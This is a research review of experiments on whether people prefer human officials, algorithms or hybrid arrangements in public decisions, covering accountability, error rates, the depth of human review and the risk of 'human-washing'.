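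But the person who answers for a decision need not be the one closest to the case. Public officials have long accepted limits on their freedom in return for protection from blame when they follow the rules, and responsibility passes up the hierarchy to elected politicians. Schmitz and Bryson think AI can fit into this structure if human lines of accountability are clear and just, staff can verify that the system works, and the system does not damage the agency's legitimacy or its ability to serve the public over the long term. When a system leaves no one clearly responsible, Schmitz and Bryson blame the design of the institution and the technology, because both could have been designed differently.

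Staff do not have to understand every calculation to check a system. If it highlights where two documents disagree, an official can read both and see whether it is right. Checking is much harder when a system predicts that someone will commit fraud, because the file may contain nothing that shows whether the prediction is true. An agency that wants to answer for such a system needs to test it on many past cases.

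Canada's directive makes the assistant deputy minister in charge of a programme, or another named official, responsible for assessing the system's impact and meeting the directive's other requirements. That official can change the system or stop using it, so it is fairer to blame her than a clerk.

Making senior people responsible can also fail. Ministers and senior officials were in charge of Robodebt throughout, yet it raised unlawful debts for more than four years. The Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal in January 2021, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the election two months later and stayed in office. Voters judge a government on many issues, so an election is a poor way to hold anyone responsible for a particular benefits system.

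Replacing case officials also weakens a check on bad policy, and a responsible minister cannot make up for that loss. Officials have different moral outlooks, and some of them question bad instructions or expose them to the public. Schmitz and Bryson warn that widespread automation could reduce this variety and weaken an agency's resistance to extreme policies. This complicates the case against noise, because the same differences that make officials' decisions inconsistent may also lead one of them to refuse to go along with a bad policy. But agencies can preserve this check by keeping enough officials with real authority, even if those officials do not decide every routine claim.

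A minister who answers for 100,000 decisions may still do nothing for a claimant whose case nobody has noticed. A claimant who is refused needs to know the reasons and to be able to challenge the refusal before a person who can overturn it. A reviewer who handles only disputed cases is more likely to have time to read the file, and can more fairly be held responsible for the decision.

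## Whether the preference survives when accuracy is stated

Researchers can test whether the preference for a human depends on beliefs about accuracy by telling participants how often humans and algorithms make mistakes. Such experiments alone cannot establish why people prefer a human, because the four explanations often predict the same result.

| Why people want a human | If the system's errors become rarer | If people learn that involving a human does not reduce errors | If the human does less |
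|---|---|---|---|
| A human catches mistakes | Preference weakens | Preference weakens | Preference weakens |
| People misjudge algorithms and officials | Little change, if each remaining error still counts heavily against the system | Preference weakens, unless people simply mind a machine's errors more | Little change, if people overrate any human |
| A human treats people as individuals | Little change | Little change | Preference weakens |
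| A person must answer for the decision | Little change | Little change | Little change, as long as someone still has to answer |

If people stop preferring human involvement once they know the error rates, they may have preferred it because they expected reviewers to catch mistakes, or because they misjudged how accurate officials and algorithms are. If they still prefer it, they may want to be treated as individuals or to have someone to blame.

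Some beliefs also fit more than one explanation. Chen and colleagues found that people doubted a machine judge's thoroughness. Those doubts could reflect a wish for the right answer, for respectful treatment, or for both.

### Judges and algorithms with equal records

Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, surveyed 9,030 American adults between May and July 2022. Each participant considered either bail or bank loans and chose one decision-maker from each of ten pairs. This was a conjoint experiment, meaning that the decision-makers' features varied at random so that the researchers could estimate how much each feature mattered.

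A table showed each decision-maker's record. In the bail version, it listed how often defendants committed a crime after a mistaken release, and how often the decision-maker wrongly jailed low-risk white defendants and low-risk minority defendants. In the loan version, it listed the default rate and how often the decision-maker wrongly refused low-risk applicants from each group.

About a third of the participants, 2,983 people, compared a human with an algorithm. The others compared two humans or two algorithms. The researchers drew the figures for humans and algorithms from the same range, so neither had a better record on average. People still chose the human more often, by 7.6 percentage points for bail (roughly 54 to 46) and 4.3 for loans.

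Participants also rated the humans' performance more highly, although it was no better. They may have interpreted the same figures more favorably when the figures were attributed to a judge, which would support the view that people misjudge human performance. Or they may have used the rating to express a general liking for judges.

The results give a rough exchange rate between human involvement and performance. Across the whole survey, each extra percentage point on the crime rate lowered a decision-maker's chance of selection by about 1.1 points, and each extra point on the default rate lowered it by about 4.3. The human's lead was therefore worth about

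7.6 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 7 points of the crime rate

4.3 ÷ 4.3 = 1 point of the default rate

Crime rates in the experiment ranged from 10 to 50 per cent and default rates only from 0 to 10, so people may have judged a rate by how high it was compared with the others they saw. The calculation behind these figures also includes people who never compared a human with an algorithm. When Bansak and Paulson include only people who did, the figure for bail is 8 points, and they conclude that a majority would choose an algorithm with that advantage.

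A majority would probably need less than that. When people must choose between the two, each one-point drop in the crime rate under the algorithm raises its chance of being chosen by about 1.1 points and lowers the judge's by the same amount, so the gap narrows by 2.2 points. By this estimate, the algorithm would be chosen as often as a judge if its crime rate were about 3.5 points lower, and as often as a bank manager if its default rate were half a point lower.

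Whether a real algorithm could offer that much depends on the crime rate under the judges' own decisions. The largest cut in crime in Kleinberg and colleagues' New York simulation was 24.7 per cent. That would lower a crime rate of 30 per cent by 7.4 points, which is more than enough, but a rate of 12 per cent by only about 3 points.

### People who are hard to persuade

Respondents differed widely around these averages. After the bail choices, about 40 per cent of those who had compared humans with algorithms said that, in the real world, judges are both fairer and better at keeping crime low. This group had chosen the judge 63 per cent of the time. About 33 per cent said the same of algorithms, and that group had chosen the algorithm 56 per cent of the time. Republicans favoured the judge by 12.7 points and Democrats by 4.5.

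So people seem to have used their own beliefs about accuracy even though the task supplied the figures. This would make sense if they did not fully trust the figures, and it means stating an error rate does not guarantee people will use it. But Bansak and Paulson asked about these beliefs after participants had made their choices, so some may have been justifying them. The question also offered two kinds of algorithm and only one kind of human. Someone who answered at random would have been placed in the pro-algorithm group four times as often as in the pro-human one, so that group probably includes people with no firm view.

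People's stated priorities can also differ from their choices. When asked directly about bail, 26 per cent of participants said their top priority was equal treatment of white and minority defendants, while 20 per cent named a low rate of wrongful jailing. In their choices, however, closing a 20-point gap between the two groups counted about as much as lowering both groups' rates by 3 points. Participants had to work out the gap themselves, which may have reduced its influence. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about interviews in which people explain why they want a human.

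Other studies describe the decision-makers without stating their error rates. In *Do People Like Algorithms?* (2023), Sunstein and Reisch report findings they call highly preliminary. People who knew nothing about either the human or the algorithm split about evenly between them. A very brief account of the data behind the algorithm moved many of them towards it. But at least a third had a clear preference for one or the other that brief information did not change (Berkman Klein Center, *Do People Like Algorithms?*, 2023).

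The even split may not hold for the general public. In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) surveyed nationally representative samples in six countries about ten decisions, most of which involved serious risks. A strong majority preferred a human in every country.

### Job seekers and the value of a human

Bansak and Paulson's participants judged decisions about other people, and none saw a hybrid arrangement. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers which of two hiring systems they would rather have judge them. Each made eight such choices.

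In some systems, the AI decided alone. In others, it made suggestions to a human who decided, or it screened out some applicants before a human chose among the rest. Each system wrongly rejected about 10, 20 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants. The researchers also varied whether applicants got an explanation, could ask for a human evaluation from the start, could have a human review a rejection, and were protected by an independent bias audit.

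| Change to the hiring system | Effect on the chance that people choose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 |
| A human decides, with either kind of AI help | +27.2 |
| A human reviews a rejection on request | +15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | +12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
| An independent body audits for bias | +6.8 |

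Applicants valued having a human decide about as much as removing two-thirds of the wrongful rejections. They placed about the same value on the two features that let them ask for a human, taken together. This suggests an employer could meet much of the demand for human involvement by making a person available to applicants who want one, although applicants in the experiment did not have to wait or pay for a review.

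The preference for a human did not grow as the system made more mistakes, although it should have if people wanted the human to catch them. Compared with AI deciding alone, including a human raised the chance of selection by 28.5 points when the system wrongly rejected 10 per cent of qualified applicants, 28.9 points at 20 per cent and 23.9 points at 30 per cent.

Wang and colleagues used an equivalence test to check whether each feature kept its value between the lowest and highest error rates. Before looking at the data, they decided that a shift of up to 5 points in either direction would be too small to matter. They would conclude that a feature had kept its value only if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the shift lay inside that range.

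The preference for human review of a rejection survived when accuracy was stated. The value of such a review changed by only 0.1 points, with an interval from −2.0 to 2.2. This is striking because the review is meant to overturn wrongful rejections. The preferences for the audit and for the option of a human from the start also survived.

Human involvement in the decision itself did not pass the test, because a fall of more than 5 points in its value remained possible. The estimated fall was 4.6 points, with an interval from −6.7 to −2.5. This fall was not significant in a different statistical model. It may partly reflect that people chose systems with a 30 per cent error rate only 36 per cent of the time, which left less room for the absence of a human to lower the figure further. It is therefore unclear whether the value of human involvement fell or held steady, but the data show no sign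 that it rose.

The comparison between the two hybrids is even harder to explain by a wish to catch mistakes. When the AI screens applicants first, the human never sees the people it rejects and so cannot reverse those decisions. Yet the margin by which applicants preferred the human to see everyone was only 3 points, and it did not grow with the error rate. The individual-treatment view does not easily explain this result either, since an applicant whom the AI screens out gets no individual attention from a human. Perhaps applicants cared most that a human had the final say, or did not think through what screening meant.

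It is also unclear how people understood the error rate. If they took it as the record of the whole system, including the human, they wanted a human involved even though they knew this would not reduce wrongful rejections below the stated rate. If they took it as the AI's record before human review, they should have valued the human more as the error rate rose. Neither reading supports the simple version of the view that people want a human to catch mistakes, although they could have been thinking of other mistakes, such as hiring someone unqualified.

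### From job applications to public decisions

Hiring differs from government decisions in ways that could make human involvement matter either more or less. A rejected job applicant can apply elsewhere, and an employer may choose freely among qualified people. A disability claimant may be legally entitled to the benefit and has only one agency to ask, so she might care more about dealing with a person, but also more about accuracy. Public agencies answer to elected politicians, which could make involving a person in each case seem less necessary. In the RAND experiment, the gap between algorithm and human was wider for hiring than for unemployment benefits, though the two cases differed in other respects.

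Choosing a human also does not show that someone considers the alternative illegitimate. Wang and colleagues separately asked whether an employer that uses AI in hiring has the right to decide that way. The average answer was 2.85 out of 5, but the average intention to apply to such employers was higher, at 3.24. People's preference for a human, measured by their choices, was only weakly related to either answer, although each person made only eight choices, so the measure of individual preference is rough.

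The participants came from an online research panel and do not represent all job seekers. Three-quarters said an AI system had already evaluated them, so most were familiar with the experience.

### The case that people mainly want accurate and cheap decisions

People's preference for a human may be too weak to be much of a puzzle. On this view, they want public services to get things right without costing too much, and better performance can easily outweigh the small added appeal of a human. The best support comes from *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023), which reports an experiment in which 2,143 people in Britain chose between systems for processing work visas and residents' parking permits. Some read about parking permits that depended on location, which left officials little discretion, and others about permits that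 depended on need, which left them a lot.

The table shows how each change affected the chance that people chose a system, in percentage points.

| Change | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's accuracy rises from 80% to 99% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Cost of each application rises from £10 to £100 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| Applicants lose the right to appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
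| The human's share of the decision rises from none to 75% | +4 | +3 | +1 |

Accuracy mattered at least four times as much as human involvement in every case, and the effect of human involvement was clearly significant only for visas. Fairness ratings followed a similar pattern. Where officials had a lot of discretion over parking permits, people seemed to like a 25 per cent human share best, though the evidence is weak. The University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness* suggests that people were worried about human bias, but the experiment did not include a question about their reasons.

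Bansak and Paulson's results point the same way. Moving from the worst crime rate to the best changed a decision-maker's chance of selection by about 44 percentage points, nearly six times the judge's lead. Some people also prefer algorithms to begin with. In *Worse Than Human?*, Bambauer and Risch (2022) asked about 4,000 people who should make one of four hypothetical decisions, and studied how preferences shifted when the human or the algorithm was more accurate, faster or cheaper. They found a preference for algorithms that the University of Arizona's *Algorithms are Making Many of Your Decisions* calls "genuinely surprising".

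Accuracy also seems to matter more than speed. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* describes an experiment in which 800 Americans chose between AI programmes for deciding welfare claims. They read that public servants take 40 working days to decide a claim and wrongly reject 30 per cent of claims. Among those who answered from their own point of view, a higher risk of wrongful rejection influenced choices about four times as much as a shorter wait. Both options were always AI programmes, so the experiment does not show how many people would have kept the public servants.

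The argument succeeds as a claim about relative importance, at least for permits, but is less successful at explaining the preference away, because Horvath and colleagues never offered people full automation. Even when the algorithm made 100 per cent of the decision, the description said that an administrator processed the application. If people mainly dislike having no human involved at all, as the German budget experiment suggests, this design would miss most of the effect. Wang and colleagues did include AI deciding alone, and found that involving a human mattered as much as a large improvement in accuracy.

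The size of an effect also depends on the range of accuracy that researchers choose. Raising an algorithm's accuracy from 80 to 99 per cent removes 95 per cent of its errors, but few agencies will ever choose between options that far apart. When two options differ by only a percentage point or two, a small preference for a human may decide which one people support.

The permit data have a further problem, which affects other experiments of this kind. If an official makes 75 per cent of the decision, the algorithm's accuracy should matter much less than if the algorithm makes all of it. Horvath and colleagues found no consistent sign of this. People may have treated each line of the table as a separate good or bad point and added them up, without considering how one line changed the importance of another. If participants in Wang and colleagues' study did the same, the value they placed on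 human involvement would have stayed much the same across error rates, even if they wanted mistakes caught. That possibility weakens the study's evidence against the mistake-catching view, although it does not explain why people gave human involvement so much weight.

Horvath and colleagues also gave participants only the algorithm's accuracy, so participants had to guess how often the officials were right. They ran their survey in December 2019, when most people had far less experience of AI than they do now.

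### The missing test of human noise

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people still want an official to decide once they know how much officials disagree with one another, and therefore how much the decision depends on which official they get. Some experiments state the officials' error rate, as the welfare study did, and others describe the officials' expertise.

An error rate cannot stand in for a measure of disagreement. Suppose officials get 10 per cent of claims wrong. If the same difficult files defeat all of them, two officials with the same file will always agree. If every official is equally likely to slip on any file, two officials will disagree on

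2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 per cent

of files. A good experiment would therefore hold accuracy constant and vary only the disagreement.

In one version, all participants would read about an invented benefits agency whose officials and automated system each get 10 per cent of claims wrong. The system always gives the same answer for the same file. Half the participants would be told that two officials given the same file disagree 2 per cent of the time, and the other half would be told 18 per cent. Participants would then read about a refusal by either an official or the system and rate how fair it was, whether the decision-maker had the right to decide, and whether the claimant should accept the result even if she disagreed with it. The study would test how far the official's lead over the system in these ratings shrinks when disagreement is high.

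If the official's lead were a third of a standard deviation and high disagreement halved it, the experiment would need about 1,100 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Adding two groups who see no figure for disagreement could show whether people already assume that officials are noisy.

If the lead shrank, that would suggest that people prefer human involvement partly because they don't know how noisy human decisions are. The mistake-catching view predicts no change, because accuracy is the same in both versions, and the answerability view predicts little change. On the individual-treatment view, the lead could shrink or grow, because some people would see disagreement between officials as unequal treatment and others would see it as a sign that officials respond to the person in front of them.

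A single percentage may not mean much to participants, so the researchers might also show them one file with two different results. For example, in a University of Cambridge article on research by Uhl and Pickett, one judge punishes a burglary with probation and another punishes an identical burglary with a year in prison. Uhl says that noise is "not that visible", even to judges, who assume that their colleagues decide as they do.

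Real figures would make a second version more convincing. *Noise in judicial decision‐making* draws on a Polish exam for early-career judges, with a 390-minute sentencing task that affected their careers. This is much closer to real work than a short invented case. Manchanda and colleagues found that a model trained on one Texas magistrate's decisions did much worse at predicting another's, but the public would more easily understand the share of cases on which two officials disagree.

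People might learn all this and still prefer an official. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* quotes Köbis and Mossink (2021), who attribute some of the resistance to algorithms to a belief that human errors are random and algorithmic errors are systematic. Someone who believes this may even find disagreement among officials reassuring, because a second official might approve a claim that the first wrongly refused, while an algorithm that wrongly refused it would do so every time.

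## Whether people care how much the human does

Suppose two agencies use the same system to assess disability claims. At one, an official spends half an hour on each file and forms her own view before she decides. At the other, an official looks at each file for 20 seconds and signs. If people want a human who catches mistakes, considers what is unusual about a claimant or answers for a decision she has really made, the second official should add very little legitimacy. If people rate the two agencies as equally legitimate, they either want something that even a nominal reviewer provides or overestimate what the second official does.

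Studies that vary how much the human contributes have produced conflicting results, though there may be a pattern. People seem to mind when an official skips most cases, but not when a judge looks at a case only briefly.

### Four degrees of human involvement

In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) asked 1,598 people in the United States to rate the fairness of three kinds of public decision. Police decided whether to search everyone in a small part of a city for weapons, based on the risk of violent assaults there. A school board decided whether to admit an applicant, based on the applicant's chance of graduating. An immigration authority decided where to send a refugee, based on the refugee's chance of finding work.

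Each participant read about all three decisions, with the same one of four arrangements each time:

- **Human alone.** An official analyses the case and decides.
- **Human always analyses.** An algorithm assesses the case, and the official always makes her own assessment too before she decides.
- **Human sometimes analyses.** The official usually relies on the algorithm alone and analyses only some cases herself, though she remains free to decide differently.
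- **Algorithm alone.** The official cannot override the algorithm.

Participants did not learn how any case turned out. The table shows their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Decision | Human alone | Human always analyses | Human sometimes analyses | Algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police searches | 4.51 | 5.02 | 4.74 | 4.50 |
| School admissions | 5.15 | 5.29 | 4.86 | 4.70 |
| Placing refugees | 5.00 | 5.29 | 4.94 | 4.71 |
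| All three | 4.89 | 5.20 | 4.84 | 4.64 |

How often the official did her own analysis clearly affected the ratings. Compared with an algorithm alone, an official who always did her own analysis raised the overall rating by 0.56 points, while one who only sometimes did so raised it by 0.20 points, a little over a third as much.

Even so, people rated the official who usually followed the algorithm about as fair as one who worked without it, and the difference of 0.05 points was not significant. The exception was school admissions, where the board that usually followed the algorithm scored significantly lower than the board working alone. In other areas, an agency that only wanted to match its current officials' fairness rating could apparently let them skip most of the analysis.

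The police results show that a human doesn't always make a decision seem fairer. People rated an officer alone no higher than an algorithm alone. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach think this may reflect a loss of trust in the police after repeated abuses. But people rated the two together about half a point higher than either alone, perhaps because they wanted the officer and the algorithm to check each other.

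Participants also rated how accurate they expected each procedure to be. Expected accuracy was highest when the official always did her own analysis (5.20) and about the same for the human alone (4.90) and the algorithm alone (4.83). Controlling for these expectations removed much of the advantage of full analysis over the human alone, but hardly changed the penalty for full automation. So the wish to catch mistakes may explain why people like a thorough reviewer, but not why they dislike having no human at all. However, the accuracy question came straight after the fairness question, so some people may have chosen an accuracy rating to match their fairness rating.

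The sample was not typical of the country. Participants came from Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, 63 per cent were men, and most had a degree. They gave similar answers when asked whether they would want a procedure for their own case and for the general public. This is some evidence that people do not become far more demanding when they imagine themselves as the claimant, although people who have actually been refused might.

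### A judge who takes only a brief look

The 2026 paper by Chen and colleagues on the "fairness gap" between human and machine judges had a more troubling result than the previous experiment, with which it shares two authors. In two experiments, 7,651 participants rated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human judge, an algorithm or a hybrid of the two.

The researchers also varied whether the judge's review was thorough or brief, in both the human and the hybrid courts. Including the human courts helps show whether people excuse a hasty judge because she has an algorithm to help her or because they pay little attention to any judge's effort.

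As in earlier work, people rated the algorithm deciding alone as less fair than a human. The hybrid procedure removed that gap even when the judge's scrutiny was minimal. Chen and colleagues describe their participants as insensitive to the intensity of the review.

The experiments were probably large enough to detect an effect of scrutiny as large as the difference between an official who always analyses the case and one who sometimes does, which was 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. If the participants divided about evenly among the five versions, each version had about 1,500 people. If ratings also varied as much as in the 2022 robot-court experiments, the margin of error for comparing two versions would be about 0.13 points.

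The results may differ because the two teams' weaker reviewers did different amounts of work. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's official left most cases to the algorithm and told the public, in effect, that nobody would analyse them, while the judge in the later experiments briefly reviewed the case. People may therefore care whether a human considers the case but not how long it takes. A brief review can also sound reasonable, since a judge who receives a finished analysis has less to do, and some bail hearings need little time.

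Full automation lowered the ratings, but merely giving a judge help from an algorithm seems to lower them little, if at all. Simmons similarly found in 2018 that 600 people rated bail decisions no differently whether or not a computer program helped the judge.

### Whom the judge reassures

The hybrid procedure fully closed the gap among white participants and among conservatives. Among Black liberals it closed only part of it.

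The reported racial pattern changed somewhat as the research grew. An abstract from September 2025, when the team had just over 4,800 observations, reported that Black participants also saw a fairness gap, but a significantly smaller one than white participants did. By March 2026, with more than 7,400 observations, the team emphasized that Black participants rated hybrid courts as substantially less fair than white participants did. These findings can all be true, but the results for particular groups deserve more caution than the overall result.

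One reason for the difference may be that a human judge reassures only people who trust human judges. Someone who expects discrimination from both the court and the risk score has little reason to feel better when the court reviews the score. The police results only partly support this idea. People rated an officer working alone no higher than the algorithm alone, but they gave a higher rating when an officer added her own analysis to the algorithm's. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) provides more support, from an experiment with 223 people. Of the characteristics varied in the experiment, only the decision-maker's profile changed how people judged the decision-maker's ability, good intentions and integrity. The judgments of ability and integrity in turn affected fairness ratings.

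Race alone does not predict the reaction, though. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's sample, Black participants gave higher fairness ratings than others and expected more accuracy, even from the algorithm deciding alone (5.34 against 4.68). None of those decisions were made in court, and Black Americans who do small online tasks for money may view computers differently from other Black Americans.

An agency that looked only at average ratings would miss these differences. It could conclude that a quick human review had resolved people's concerns, even though those with the most reason to fear the system remained unconvinced.

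### A supervisor who may never see the file

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found no benefit from human oversight. Their 267 participants read about Kim, whose application for a bank loan had been rejected. Some read that the process was fully automated, and others that a bank employee oversaw the decision whenever the system's confidence was low. The researchers also varied whether Kim wanted the money for a house or a holiday, whether the bank explained the rejection, and whether Kim could contest it.

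Participants rated the procedure on seven questions about matters such as consistency, bias and the chance to correct a mistake. The average rating was almost the same with and without the employee. In an unplanned analysis, oversight slightly lowered the ratings for consistency and lack of bias, which makes sense if people think a human brings in personal judgment.

This result may not contradict the court experiments, because the computer may have rejected Kim without a human seeing the case. The employee stepped in only when the system's confidence was low, and participants did not learn whether it was low for Kim. If people want a human to consider the individual case, this arrangement offers them very little.

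That explanation doesn't explain every result. Yurrita and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Wang and others (not the team that studied job seekers) in which a human supervised every decision, and it also produced no evidence that people thought a hybrid fairer than full automation. Gescher (2023), in *The Human Touch in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Decision-Making*, a university thesis that studied 797 employees, compared three ways of combining humans and AI in management decisions. Only some of them seemed fairer than full automation.

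The loan study was also too small to exclude a modest benefit. With about 133 people on each side of the comparison, its margin of error was roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. That is small enough to rule out a gain of about 0.36 standard deviations, as a fully involved official produced in the public-sector experiment, but not the 0.13 from an official who sometimes did her own analysis. The researchers calculated that their data were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one. That ratio depends on the size of effect one expects, and it is weaker evidence against a small effect than against a large one.

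People showed more concern about human involvement in their comments than in their ratings. Whether or not they had read about the employee, 75 of the 267 asked for more of it, for instance to deal with borderline cases or to let Kim talk to someone. But 47 mentioned the speed of a process without people, and 39 thought a computer would help to remove human bias.

### The claimant's control and the official's control

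In the loan study, giving Kim the right to contest the decision strongly raised the ratings. In one version, Kim could object and supply more information to the person or computer that had made the decision. In another, Kim could ask a new person to decide again from the same information. The two kinds of appeal raised the procedural fairness rating by similar amounts, even though the first could return the case to the same computer. Participants clearly favored the new human reviewer only on the question about ethics.

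Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they have slight control over its predictions. This resembles the public's satisfaction with a brief human review but may not explain it, because the forecasters in their experiments controlled the answer themselves. They could change a prediction they disliked, knew whether they had changed it, and had their own money at stake.

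A claimant has no such control. The official can overturn the system's recommendation, but the claimant cannot make her do so and usually cannot find out whether she considered it. Their interests may conflict, because an official with a target to meet saves time by agreeing with the system. The forecasting result therefore supports giving the claimant some control, through an appeal or a chance to add evidence, more directly than it supports letting an official override the system.

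Being able to appeal raised participants' ratings of Kim's chance to express a view by a point or more, but the ratings stayed negative. On a scale from −3 to 3, they averaged −1.84 without a right to contest, and −0.81 and −0.65 with the two kinds of appeal.

### Human-washing

Chen and colleagues' findings imply a danger of "human-washing", or making a flawed system look legitimate by adding a nominal reviewer. If the public gives a hasty reviewer as much credit as a careful one, an agency has little reason to pay for careful review.

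The savings could be large. An agency with 100,000 claims a year would need 50,000 hours, or about 30 full-time officials, to spend half an hour on each file. At 20 seconds a file, the same claims would take about 560 hours, a third of one official's working year. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach point out that the arrangement people liked best saves no human analysis, because the official still does her own work on every case. An agency that buys a system to cut costs will be drawn to the cheaper review, and fairness surveys may not show that anything is wrong.

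Human-washing can work even when people are told how little the human does. Participants in the court experiments read that the human review was brief and still rated the hybrid court as fair as a human one. So requiring agencies to disclose how long their reviewers spend on each case might do little to protect the public, at least if the disclosure is a line in a longer text.

A reviewer's quick signature persuades people to accept a bad system as readily as a good one, so their approval doesn't show whether the system is any good. The signature may also quieten the complaints that would otherwise lead someone to find a fault like the one in Robodebt. When the system is good, the signature arguably does no harm. If the system makes fewer mistakes than officials and the signature persuades people to accept it, claimants get better decisions with less resentment. A reviewer who barely intervenes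 might even be preferable to an active one, given the evidence that reviewers often make an accurate system's results worse.

Public approval is a poor test of whether human involvement is meaningful. The European and British rules on automated decisions depend, in different ways, on whether a person really decided. An agency with a nominal reviewer could fail that legal test even though people still rated it as very fair.

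### Three ways to read the indifference to scrutiny

People might value the human's authority in itself. They may want a person to make the final decision and be able to take the blame, whether or not she uses her power carefully. That would explain why a brief review closed the gap in the court experiments, and it would fit the job seekers who cared a great deal that a human made the hiring decision but little whether she saw all the applicants.

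Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's results show that people care about more than the official's authority. People rated the arrangement clearly higher when she analysed every case than when she analysed only some, although she had the same power to decide in both. Occasional analysis scored 0.20 points higher than full automation, but full automation removed both the official's analysis and her power to override, so either could explain the difference.

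Alternatively, people may assume that the human will act when needed. A judge who reads a file briefly might still notice that it contains the wrong man's record, and an official who analyses only some cases might pick the difficult ones. People who think this way care about mistakes but believe a short review is enough to catch the serious ones. The evidence on reviewers gives little support for that belief. In the public-sector experiment, participants expected slightly more accuracy from the official who usually followed the algorithm (5.01) than from the official working alone, which is consistent with their expecting her to catch the algorithm's serious mistakes.

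The loan study counts against this reading, though only weakly because its sample was small. The bank employee's role was to step in when the system was unsure, yet participants did not judge the bank more favourably for having her. Some may have realised that the system could be confident but wrong, in which case she would not step in.

Finally, people may not notice how little the human does. Someone reading a short text online may remember that a judge made the decision but forget that she made it quickly. Even an attentive reader has nothing to compare her speed with, because each participant sees only one level of scrutiny and may not know how long judges normally take. If so, the results reflect the design of the experiment more than what people want. A newspaper report about judges who approve recommendations in 20 seconds could then change people's minds.

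Readers do notice how much the human does when the text stresses it. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach got a response after telling participants that the decision "will usually be based on the computer algorithm alone", explaining what this meant, and repeating the arrangement in three scenarios. The word "brief" might have had more effect on the court ratings if it had been stressed in the same way.

### An experiment to separate them

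A new experiment could describe a benefits agency whose final decisions are wrong 6 per cent of the time, followed by a refusal. In the basic version, an official looks at the system's recommendation for 20 seconds and is free to overturn it. Each of the other versions would change one thing:

- The official signs the letter but has no power to overturn the recommendation.
- An audit has found that the agency's officials overturn only 2 of every 100 wrong recommendations.
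- The official spends 30 minutes on the file.
- No official sees the file.

If people value the official's authority in itself, removing her power to overturn decisions should eliminate most of her advantage over full automation, while the audit should make little difference. If they assume that she will act when needed, both changes should lower the ratings. The final error rate needs to be the same in every version, because otherwise participants would also learn from the audit that the claimant was more likely to have received a wrong decision.

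Researchers could test whether people overlook the length of the review by requiring some participants in the 20-second and 30-minute versions to state it correctly before giving any ratings. If the longer review earned a higher rating only in this group, inattention would be the likely cause of the earlier result. A question about time alone might hint that time ought to matter, so the researchers should also ask about other details, such as the claimant's age and the type of benefit.

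All three readings could be partly true, and the design would let researchers estimate how much each contributes. It would need about 940 people in each of seven groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points, assuming the standard deviation of 1.55 that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach used in their calculations. That is about 6,600 people in total, fewer than took part in the court experiments.

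The researchers could then tell everyone that the refusal was a mistake and ask for the ratings again. Existing experiments do not show how people feel about a nominal reviewer after she has missed a mistake. They might blame her and forgive the agency, or they might judge the agency more harshly than one that had never claimed a human was checking.
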